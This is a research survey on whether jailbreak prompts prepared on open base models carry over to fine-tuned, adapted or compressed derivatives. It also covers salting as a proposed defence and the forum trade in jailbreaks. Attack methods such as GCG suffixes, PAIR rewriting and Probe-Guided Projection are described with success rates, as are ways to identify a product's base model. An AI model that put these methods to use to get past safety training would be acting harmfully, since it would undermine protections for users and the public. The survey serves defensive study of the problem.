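# Reusing jailbreak prompts across models built on the same foundation, and salting as a defence

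## Shared base models, jailbreaks and salted passwords

Many companies build products by adjusting a large language model that someone else trained, often one whose weights anyone can download. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak developed on a base model may also work on the models derived from it. *Salting* is a proposed defence against this reuse, in which each deployer makes a small change specific to its own copy of the model so that prompts prepared elsewhere stop working. The name comes from Vörös, in *Locking it down*, an account of research at the security company Sophos, and refers to the salts that have protected password files since the 1970s. Few studies have tested the idea directly, and they mostly concern open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, which are small and old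 by the standards of 2026.

### From one base model to many products

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most organisations cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so developers usually start from a published model and train it further, as Tan, Wen and colleagues describe in *One Leak Away* (2025). They give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which other firms have adapted for customer service, document processing and writing code.

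The published model is the *base model*, and any model a developer makes from it is a *derived model*. Engineers often use "base model" only for the raw network before any chat training. Here the term also covers chat versions that already refuse harmful requests, because the model that matters for reusing jailbreaks is the one people build on, and that is frequently a chat version.

Fine-tuning is the standard way to make a derived model. The developer loads the base model's weights and trains them on pairs of prompts and desired answers from the new task, so that those answers become more probable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, achieves a similar effect while training far fewer numbers. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. For each weight matrix being adapted, the correction is the product of two thin matrices and has the same shape as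 the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction needs only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Developers also compress models to run them more cheaply, most often by storing each weight with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, say), which rounds the weights slightly. Some products leave the weights unchanged. A company can launch a "new" assistant just by writing a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before everything the user types.

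### How models refuse, and how jailbreaks get around it

A model trained only on internet text will continue a request for something dangerous much as it would a request for a recipe, so developers train it to refuse. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey that Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) later extended to 2026, describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on curated examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model further towards the kind those people prefer.

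Both methods make refusal the more probable continuation for requests that resemble the ones in training, but the model can still produce the dangerous text. A jailbreak is a prompt for which refusal is no longer the more probable continuation. Derived models have an extra problem because fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. Peng and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and others that further training compromises safety even when the new data are harmless.

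People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play stories and similar devices. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated this with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG is a *suffix attack*, which searches for a string that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model likely to open its answer by agreeing. The search uses gradients, which show how changes to the string would affect the probability of that opening, and computing them requires the model's weights.

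### What the attacker can reach

Because of that requirement, jailbreak research classifies attackers by their access to the target. Tan and colleagues distinguish three levels. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the weights and can compute anything the owner can, including gradients. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. Even so, PAIR, a black-box method in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each reply, often needs fewer than 20 queries to find a working jailbreak, according to Peng and colleagues. With *no-box* access, the attacker cannot query the target at all before sending the finished prompt.

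Tan and colleagues study an attacker who has no-box access to a company's derived model but white-box access to the public base model it was built on. The attacker knows which base model the company used but nothing about its fine-tuning data or settings. With no-box access alone they would have to guess, but with the base model they can prepare prompts in advance and send them to the target unchanged. Such a prompt is a *precomputed jailbreak*, and its success on a model other than the one it was prepared on is *transfer*. They can send the same prompts to every product built on that base, including future ones.

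This assumption understates what real attackers can do, since anyone can type into a public chatbot and see its response. It is useful because it isolates how much a shared base model alone helps an attacker.

### Counting successes

Two rates measure this. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer from the model under test. The *transfer success rate* (TSR) is the share that succeed on both the source model, where the attacker prepared them, and the target:

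ASR = prompts that succeed on the model ÷ all prompts tried

TSR = prompts that succeed on source and target ÷ all prompts tried

Suppose an attacker prepares 200 prompts on a base model and 150 of them work there. On a derived model, 96 of the 200 work, of which 90 also worked on the base model and 6 did not. The ASR is 75% on the base model and 48% on the derived model, and the TSR is 90 out of 200, or 45%.

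The attacker probably cares most that 90 of the 150 working prompts, or 60%, carried over, which neither rate shows. The TSR can never exceed the ASR on the source model, so a weak attack gets a low TSR even if every prompt that works also transfers. Some experimenters test only prompts that already succeeded on the base model. In the example, this shrinks the denominator to 150, which raises the TSR from 45% to 60% and makes the target's ASR 60% as well.

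In 2023 researchers often used a list of phrases to decide whether an answer was harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in this. It lists 29 strings, mostly apologies and words like "illegal", and counts any answer that contains none of them as a successful attack. This rule counts babble as a jailbreak, and it counts a complete answer as a refusal if the answer mentions that the act is illegal. Tan and colleagues instead use a second language model to classify each answer. That is surely better, though Peng and colleagues warn that these automated judges have systematic biases too. Because the methods differ, an ASR from 2023 may not measure the same thing as one from 2025.

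### Password tables and salts

A computer that checks passwords has to store something to check them against. Early systems stored the passwords themselves, so anyone who read the file learned every password. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes an incident at MIT in the early 1960s in which a software error swapped two temporary files, and for a time the system printed everyone's password on every terminal at login instead of the daily message.

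The remedy was to store only a *hash* of the password, not the password itself. A hash function quickly turns a password into a scrambled string, but recovering the password from that string is impractical. At login, the system hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

An attacker who steals the file of hashes can still guess passwords by hashing candidate words and looking for each result in the file. On the computers Morris and Thompson used, one guess against their first scheme took 1.25 milliseconds, so trying a dictionary of 250,000 words took about five minutes. A search of this kind found about a third of the 3,289 passwords they had collected from users.

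Worse, the attacker needs to do this only once. If every system uses the same function, the word "sunshine" has the same hash on all of them. The attacker can hash the whole dictionary in advance, keep the table, and use it to look up the hashes in any password file obtained later. *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Oechslin, 2003) refined this method with *rainbow tables*, which save space by storing only the two ends of long chains of hashes and recomputing the middle when needed. Windows then still supported an old hash function that gave the same password the same hash on every machine. With 1.4 gigabytes of precomputed data, enough to fit on two CD-ROMs, Oechslin could crack 99.9% of the alphanumeric passwords behind such hashes in 13.6 seconds.

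Morris and Thompson had described the cure more than twenty years before. When a user chooses a password, the system draws a random number, the *salt*, attaches it to the password and hashes the two together. It writes the salt next to the hash in the password file, in the clear, because it needs the salt again at the next login. Their salt had 12 bits and so 4,096 possible values, which means that "sunshine" now has 4,096 different hashes and a table has to hold them all. With the same dictionary, and at the same 1.25 milliseconds per hash, the work comes to this:

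| What the attacker does | Without salt | With a 12-bit salt |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares a table that works on any stolen file | 250,000 hashes, 5 minutes | 1.02 billion hashes, 15 days |
| Searches one stolen file of 1,000 accounts, each with a different salt | 250,000 hashes, 5 minutes | 250 million hashes, 3.6 days |
| Searches for the password of one account | 250,000 hashes, 5 minutes | 250,000 hashes, 5 minutes |

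In 1979, computing the table in advance was impractical because it would have taken fifteen days of machine time and needed storage for a billion entries. It would be practical now, so salts have become longer. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, calls for salts of at least 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion possible values.

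The bottom row of the table stays the same however long the salt is. Someone who wants one particular account reads its salt from the file, attaches it to each word in the dictionary and finishes in five minutes, just as before. Because a salt doesn't make a weak password harder to guess in this way, NIST has other requirements too, including a minimum of 15 characters where a password is the only safeguard, and a hashing scheme that can be adjusted to make each guess take more computation.

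### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

For language models, the shared base model corresponds to the shared hash function, the attacker's stock of precomputed jailbreaks to the table, and the many derived models to the stolen files. The salt is the change that a deployer makes to its own copy. Salting a model, like salting passwords, is a defence against attackers who target many systems. Morris and Thompson described a spectrum of attackers, from someone after one specific password (usually the administrator's) to someone collecting passwords from as many systems as possible, and they judged that their work mostly frustrated the collector.

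A password salt can be public because the protection comes from a password that is hard to guess. Language models have so far had no equivalent of a strong password. When Zou and colleagues ran the suffix attack on Vicuna, an open chat model whose weights they held, they elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Anyone who obtains the weights of a salted model, or manages to reproduce the change that salted it, can run the same search on the salted version, so the salt must stay secret. In password security, a secret value that also goes into the hash and is stored away from the password file is called a *pepper*. NIST recommends using one, which it calls a "secret key", and preferably keeping it inside protected hardware. "Peppering" would therefore have been a more accurate word for what deployers of language models need to do.

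Jailbreaks also differ from passwords in what counts as a success. Two hashes either match exactly or don't, and for practical purposes only one password opens the account. A jailbreak succeeds with some probability, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails at the first attempt may work at the third. Many quite different prompts can also unlock the same answer. If a salt cut the attack success rate of 1,000 precomputed prompts from 90% to 2%, that would be a large effect, but an attacker who needs only one working prompt would still have 20.

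Probably the most important difference between salting passwords and salting models is that related models behave alike. Hash functions are designed so that changing one bit of the input produces a very different output, and a table made for one salt is useless for another. A deployer, however, wants a salted model to answer ordinary questions exactly as it did before, so the change has to be small. A small change preserves most of the model's behaviour, possibly including its response to a given jailbreak. A 12-bit password salt guarantees 4,096 versions of every hash. Nobody has a comparable count for models, because two deployers may salt their copies differently and still be vulnerable to the same prompt.

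## How jailbreak prompts are collected and reused

People were posting jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared by December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Just 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over a period of more than 100 days, averaging nine each.

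Many of the jailbreaks were variations on the same text. Shen and colleagues sorted them by wording into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups appeared in two places and lasted 42 days on average. The larger groups averaged seven places and 208 days. One of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts attract more copies and variants, and so survive longer. That is plausible, but a group with more prompts will tend to have a longer gap between its first and last sighting even if its prompts are no better.

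A prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups and 129 from smaller ones on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. All the questions came from areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The table gives the attack success rates.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, most effective | Small groups, average | Small groups, most effective |
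|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The rate without any jailbreak is high because the forbidden areas included legal advice and political campaigning, where the model often answered anyway. By November, the average jailbreak worked less often than asking directly. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when asked inside one of the failed prompts, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognise the prompts. But altering a tenth of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%.

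Jailbreak prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other developers' models. With the most effective prompts, Google's PaLM 2 answered 91% of the questions, ChatGLM 97% and Vicuna 95%, compared with 53%, 60% and 48% without a jailbreak. None of these models shares a base model with ChatGPT, so attackers in 2023 could reuse prompts even across models with different bases. The case for salting therefore depends on how much more effective reused prompts are when models share a base.

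### Prompts, templates and programs

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an *exploit*, the wording that gets past the model's training, and a *payload*, the harmful request. Some prompts tie the two together, so each new request needs a new prompt. Copying such a prompt to another model takes no effort, but it is useful only to someone who wants the same answer. Piet and colleagues therefore expect attackers to use these prompts less. Neither they nor Shen and colleagues timed how long single-request prompts last. Such prompts depend on exact wording at least as much as any other kind, so they probably stop working at least as soon.

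A jailbreak template has a gap for the harmful request, so an attacker can reuse it by typing in a new one. Most of the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 seem to have been templates. The website JailbreakChat listed them and let users vote on which ones worked. A suffix found by GCG, a gradient-based search, can also work for many requests if the attacker optimises it over many at once. Piet and colleagues left such attacks out of their data because they are less common and take substantial resources and expertise to produce. Experiments on transfer often use GCG, so their results may not fully apply to ordinary attackers.

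A single update can make a template stop working, as the November figures show, but replacement templates tend to look like the old ones. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a dataset covering February to December 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, but it still recognised more than 94% of those in circulation by then.

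The attacker can also reuse a program that writes new prompts, such as the rewriting method PAIR. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes another such program, a prototype developed after a study of how 92 people wrote jailbreaks by hand. Each new prompt takes some computing time and a few queries, but little human work. If an update disables every existing prompt, the attacker can run the program again on the new version. Programs should therefore stay useful longer than the prompts they produce, though there are no measurements of how long they last, as there are for templates.

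The figures on ageing mostly reflect ChatGPT, which OpenAI can update for all its users at once. The developer of an open model, however, cannot change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, and a company may leave a product built on such a copy untouched for a long time. A prompt that works on that copy should keep working until its owner retrains the model, replaces it or puts a filter in front of it.

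### The trade in jailbreaks

More recent evidence comes mainly from security companies that monitor criminal forums. One of them, Open Measures, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and advertise them on X, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Another, Bitsight, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that jailbreaking was still the biggest topic there, and that discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters over the period.

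Sellers also build jailbreaks into software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a forum user who on 31 March 2026 posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude. By 21 June he was marketing a tool for finding weaknesses in websites. The jailbreaks were built into it, so customers did not have to know what a jailbreak was.

Other sellers avoid jailbreaks by starting from an open model. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that researchers found the open model Mistral-7B behind a "hacker AI" service under the name WormGPT. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) covers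 a similar service, Luciferus, whose seller claims to have his own model. Sophos, the company behind the salting research, judged with low confidence that the model derives from Alibaba's open Qwen models. Sophos also noted that such a service stays usable longer than a jailbroken ChatGPT because no vendor can patch it.

None of these reports describes anyone preparing a jailbreak on a base model and then using it against products derived from that model. The forum user with the tutorial attacked Claude, whose weights are not public, and the WormGPT service sold access to an open model. Investigators have observed both the reuse of prompts and the sale of derived models. Tan and colleagues assume that attackers combine the two, but this is an inference from laboratory experiments.

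The combination might be rare because someone who can download the base model can run it privately and strip out its refusals, as some members of the forums that Bitsight followed already do. If they only want harmful text, they don't need to attack anyone's product. A derived product is worth attacking when it offers something the base model lacks, such as access to customer records, tools it can operate or expensive specialist training. Attackers might also want free computing. Bitsight found a seller offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen access keys, so the victims pay for the model.

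### How many models share a base

Preparing prompts on a base model is worthwhile only if many products derive from it. The best public data on this come from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) retrieved the records of all 2,556,240 models on the site on 3 February 2026. Of these models, 750,495 (29%) had records that named a model they derived from.

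After cleaning the data, Wei and colleagues had a network of 685,139 models. It contained 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters (small add-on corrections like those from LoRA), 124,908 compressed models and 14,455 models that combined the weights of several others. These categories overlap, so dividing the derived-model counts by the base-model count does not give the number of derived models per base.

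An average would be misleading because a few models have a huge number of descendants and most have hardly any. Wei and colleagues found that the number of direct derivatives roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92, at least for models with five or more. This means models with 10 to 100 direct derivatives are about 8.3 (10^0.92) times as common as models with 100 to 1,000, but the models in the second group have ten times as many derivatives each on average. The second group therefore has slightly more derivatives in total.

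Wei and colleagues also found that 43.7% of the models in the network belong to a single cluster, meaning that a chain of parent and child links connects any two of them. These models do not all descend from one ancestor, because a model that combines two others joins their families into one cluster. The cluster also contains BERT, an older text-analysis model that is not a target for jailbreaks, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

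In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Of these, 18 were made directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Two other families they mapped were considerably larger. The model with the most direct derivatives on Hugging Face was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images.

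Long chains of derived models matter less if people mainly use models close to the base. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models two or more rounds of derivation away from a base model. Most downloads are therefore of base models or models one step removed, which should help an attacker who prepares prompts on the base.

These figures count published files, so a hobbyist's compressed copy of a model counts as much as a bank's customer service assistant. Many commercial products never appear on Hugging Face. Companies probably favour the popular base models too, but the repository data cannot show how closely their choices match the pattern on Hugging Face.

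### Finding out which base model a product uses

The attacker also needs to know which base model to prepare prompts on. Developers often disclose this, and a model's Hugging Face page frequently names the parent, so the attacker can find out without querying the model. Sellers have reasons to lie, though, as the doubtful claim about Luciferus suggests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 access points at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed to match the model the reseller claimed to offer. This was a grey market, so the failure rate is weak evidence about companies that sell openly under their own names.

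Without a trustworthy statement, an outsider can test for ancestry. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a derived model usually continues a text as its parent would. Their tester sends the same short random texts to the product, to the suspected parents and to unrelated models that serve as controls, and records only the first token of each reply. It then calculates, for each model, how often it agrees with the product:

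agreement = texts on which the two models give the same next token ÷ all texts sent

The suspected parent must agree with the product significantly more often than every control does. Suppose the parent agrees on 50% of the texts and the closest control on 46%. With 3,000 texts, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the parent's favour about once in 1,000 tests, so the result is convincing. With 500 texts, it would happen about once in 10 tests, so the tester could not conclude anything.

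The tester was run on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using 3,000 texts per model. Of the parents it named, 90 to 95% were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80 to 90% of the derived models (its recall). Accuracy was similar with only 500 texts when they were ones on which the known models tend to disagree. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case of a model with several ancestors, such as a fine-tuned version of an already fine-tuned model.

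These were small models, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, and their makers had no reason to disguise them. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knew about the test could alter the model's outputs to defeat it. A long system prompt might also make the comparison less reliable. Salting probably would not do much to hide a model's ancestry, since a salt that leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged also leaves most of the evidence intact.

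Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, address the narrower question of whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises. Their test collects one batch of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates:

distance = average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

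If both batches come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each, and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected a real change to the model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The researchers then checked 31 commercial access points for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights.

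This test is useful to an attacker mainly for confirming that a product runs a public model unmodified. If it does, a jailbreak prepared on the public copy doesn't need to transfer to a different model. If the test detects a difference, it doesn't show which model the product was built from. The test detected a difference more than half the time after light fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples.

Both tests require access to the product, which the no-box attacker in Tan and colleagues' scenario does not have. An attacker with access might do better to run PAIR, which often needs fewer than 20 queries, than to use 500 queries to identify the base model. However, the queries used to test for ancestry are harmless and unlikely to get an account banned, and an attacker with a large stock of prompts needs to run the test only once per product. Since a handful of base models have so many of the descendants,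 it may be easier to skip the test, prepare prompts on each of the popular base models and try them all.

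## How far derived models inherit jailbreaks

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much a shared base helps an attacker. They prepared jailbreaks on eight public base models and sent them unchanged to 40 models derived from those bases.

The eight were chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen and Qwen2.5, DeepSeek, Google's Gemma, and Baichuan 2. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five public datasets, one at a time. Two datasets contained general instructions, two programming tasks, and one mathematics problems. Each dataset had between 8,000 and 80,000 examples, and training went through it once. The simulated attacker had a copy of the base model and never queried the derived one.

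The test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. The transfer success rate (TSR) counts a prompt only if it worked on both models, so it leaves out any weakness that appeared only after fine-tuning.

### What holding the base model is worth

Tan and colleagues compared the suffix attack GCG with their own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP). PGP searches for prompts that jailbreak the base model and produce activations in it similar to those of prompts known to have transferred to other derived models. The table gives success rates in percent. Rates for derived models are averages over the five made from each base model.

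| Base model | GCG, tested on the base | GCG, prepared on the base, tested on derived models | GCG, prepared on the derived models themselves | PGP, tested on the base | PGP, prepared on the base, tested on derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 87 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 82 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 96 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 100 | 89.0 |
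| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 92 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 100 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 99 | 85.6 |

With GCG, an attacker who had only the base model succeeded 9.4 to 39.6% of the time, compared with 29.6 to 70.2% for one who had the derived model's weights. Dividing the TSR by the success rate on the base model suggests that roughly 36 to 56% of working prompts carried over. Light fine-tuning therefore disabled about half or more of the working GCG prompts.

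For some targets, GCG prepared on the right base model did no better than simply translating the request into other languages, which needs no base model. On models derived from Llama 2 13B, translation succeeded 25.4% of the time and GCG 9.4%. On models derived from DeepSeek, both succeeded about 17% of the time.

PGP did far better, at 62.6 to 89.0%. This is partly because it breaks the base model more often, but more of its prompts also keep working after fine-tuning, roughly 67 to 89%. On two other lists of harmful requests, its averages ranged from 54.4 to 93.4%. For every base model in the table, PGP even beat GCG prompts prepared directly on the derived models.

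To attack one derived model with PGP, Tan and colleagues used the other four from the same base to learn which prompts carry over. A real attacker could download or make such siblings, but the ones in this test were trained by the same procedure as the target and differed only in their training data. On a Llama 2 7B derivative, the success rate was 69% with all four siblings and 59% with just one.

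Two people read 50 answers from that same derivative that the judge had counted as successes, and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 went along with the request but were vague or incomplete. If the sample is representative, the 69% success rate means that about 51% of requests produced something an attacker could use.

The base model can help even an attacker who can query the target. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting method, failed on every request against all five models derived from Llama 2 7B, while PGP prompts prepared without any contact with those models succeeded on 66 to 78% of requests. PAIR is known for needing fewer than 20 queries, but its success evidently depends on the target, since it broke DeepSeek's base model on 47% of requests and Llama 3's on 4%.

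### Adapters, compression and further training

Tan and colleagues repeated the PGP test on models derived by methods other than full fine-tuning. All of these models used Alpaca, one of the general instruction datasets.

| How the derived model was made | TSR across the eight bases |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62–83% |
| LoRA | 66–85% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 54–76% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit compression | 62–86% |
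| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit compression | 57–82% |
| Fine-tuning, then watermarking | 64–85% |

With 100 requests per model, chance alone can move a rate of 70% by about nine points either way, so most of these differences mean little. LoRA and compression unsurprisingly left the prompts working, since LoRA added trainable parameters equal to only about 0.06% of the model's existing ones, and compression only rounds the weights. Watermarking here biased the choice of words so that the text can later be traced to the model, and it left the weights unchanged.

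Preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) did lower the rate for all eight bases, by 5 to 13 points. But this training used a ready-made scoring model for general preferences and did not target jailbreaks. A company that put real effort into safety training at this stage might get a larger drop.

Varying the learning rate and the number of passes through the data had little effect on how well jailbreaks transferred to a Llama 2 7B derivative. Commercial fine-tuning can go well beyond the settings tested, with millions of examples or several stages of training, and the experiment does not show how many prompts would still work afterwards.

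### Whether the base has to match

Tan and colleagues found that GCG prompts prepared on a model's own base consistently transferred to it better than prompts prepared on unrelated bases, as expected if a shared base is what makes prompts transfer. The clearest figures come from a GCG variant that prepares each prompt on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together. Its prompts succeeded on 40.2% of requests against models derived from Llama 2 7B, but on no more than 21.8% against derivatives of any other base. Against derivatives of Llama 2 13B, the larger model from the same release, they succeeded on only 0.6%.

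PGP, the stronger attack, depends less on whether the source and target share a base model. When the researchers prepared PGP prompts on the wrong base, many combinations of source and target still had success rates above 60%, though prompts from the worst source, Llama 2 13B, averaged about 37%. Matched bases usually gave the highest rates, but Tan and colleagues point out one exception: prompts prepared on Qwen 7B succeeded more often against a model derived from DeepSeek than prompts prepared on DeepSeek itself. They reasonably say this does not alter the overall pattern, but it does show that ancestry can matter less than the strength of the prompts and the weakness of the target. DeepSeek's derivatives had the highest average in the PGP test, so they may just be easy to break.

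Differences between targets are just as large when no base is shared. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved GCG by relaxing the requirement that the model's answer follow a fixed wording. Prompts prepared on Llama 3 8B then worked 50.3% of the time on average across seven other models, up from 18.4%. Success rates ranged from about 88% on Qwen2 and Vicuna to 11% on Gemma, with 72% on GPT-3.5, 21% on Llama 2 and 13.5% on GPT-4. The high rate on Qwen2 alone might have been mistaken for evidence of inheritance.

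Coming from the same developer doesn't seem to be enough either. *JailBound* (2026) reports transfer rates of 36 to 50% from Qwen2.5 14B to three smaller Qwen2.5 models from the same release but with separate weights. The rates for four Llama models with 1 to 11 billion parameters were 24 to 50%, so being in the same family helped the attacker little.

These results put a limit on what a salt can do. If a salt made a derived model as different from its base as an unrelated model is, but no better at refusing, GCG prompts from the base would mostly fail. A PGP attacker could still expect the success rates measured for mismatched models, which were often above 60%.

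### Inheritance or weaker refusals

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A derived model might therefore comply with a jailbreak prompt that worked on its base model only because it now complies with almost any request, in which case the transfer would not be evidence of inheritance.

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in Qwen2-VL, a family of models that accept images as well as text. The 7-billion-parameter base model answered 0.38% of harmful requests. After they fine-tuned its language component on 205,000 general examples, it answered 45.38%, even without an attack.

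Wang and colleagues then added images whose pixels they had optimised on the base model to produce a jailbreak. With the least visible changes, the fine-tuned model answered 91% of requests without refusing. By that measure the jailbreak transferred almost completely, but only 3.5% of the answers began with the phrase the image was meant to produce, compared with 85% on the base model. They conclude that most of the apparent jailbreaks came from weakened refusals. This probably goes too far, because the image raised the share of requests answered from 45% to 91%, and counting only answers that begin with the intended phrase misses harmful answers that begin differently.

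Wang and colleagues tested attacks on derived models that they had fine-tuned on 3,927 safety examples. These models had stronger refusals than the base, so weakened refusals cannot explain the attacks that succeeded. Ordinary attack images failed completely whenever the fine-tuning had also changed the component that processes images. If that component stayed as it was, they succeeded 24 to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. The researchers' own method, which optimises the image against many randomly altered copies of the base, succeeded 86.5% of the time on a fully retrained 7-billion-parameter model and 96.4% on one with 2 billion.

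The method also adds text asking the model to begin with the target phrase, but that text alone achieved only 1.9% on the larger model. The method's images transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. This fits an earlier result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), where images prepared on eight very similar models worked well on most other models of that kind but not at all on one trained in two stages. For text models, Tan and colleagues adapted the random-alteration idea and averaged 25%, barely better than plain GCG's 22%.

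Tan and colleagues report in an appendix that both their base models and the models fine-tuned from them answered almost none of the AdvBench requests when asked directly. The fine-tuned models therefore show little sign of weakened refusals, but a model can still refuse plain requests after becoming more susceptible to jailbreaks.

A better control is to test both the base and its derivatives with jailbreaks that were not developed on the base model. If fine-tuning had weakened refusals in general, these jailbreaks should succeed more often on the derivatives. Tan and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their tables contain the numbers for it. The method that uses other languages succeeded on 20.9% of requests on average across the eight bases and 17.1% across the derived models. DAN, a well-known role-play jailbreak, averaged 6.8% and 5.7%. The averages were also similar when GCG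 was run directly against each model, at 48.0% on the bases and 49.8% on the derivatives. A general weakening of refusals therefore explains little of the transfer in this experiment, perhaps because the fine-tuning was so light.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, controlled for refusal training. They took 75 raw models of 1 billion parameters, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each raw model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets, then calculated how closely any two models agreed on which prompts worked.

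| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Share of reliable prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same raw model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A prompt counts as reliable here if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A prompt that works 95% of the time on one model and 85% on another therefore counts as failing to transfer, which is partly why even near-identical models reach only 75%.

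The effect of a shared raw model is clear, and it persisted when the safety data changed. Chang and colleagues also subtracted the general strength of each jailbreak template and the general difficulty of each request. On the prompts where they could do this, the advantage of models with the same raw model grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Such models are alike in which particular combinations of template and request succeed, which a general tendency to comply would not explain.

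For an attacker, though, a shared training run adds a modest benefit. About 60% of reliable prompts carry over between models without it, and it adds roughly 14 percentage points. The advantage is greater for an attacker who wants only the best template. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another 67% of the time when the two models were built from the same raw model, and 27% of the time when they shared only the training text.

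What these models inherit also seems to depend more on the particular weights than on the training text. Chang and colleagues repeated a training run from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order. Small hardware and software differences still made the new model nearly as different from the original as one from a fresh run (a correlation of 0.844).

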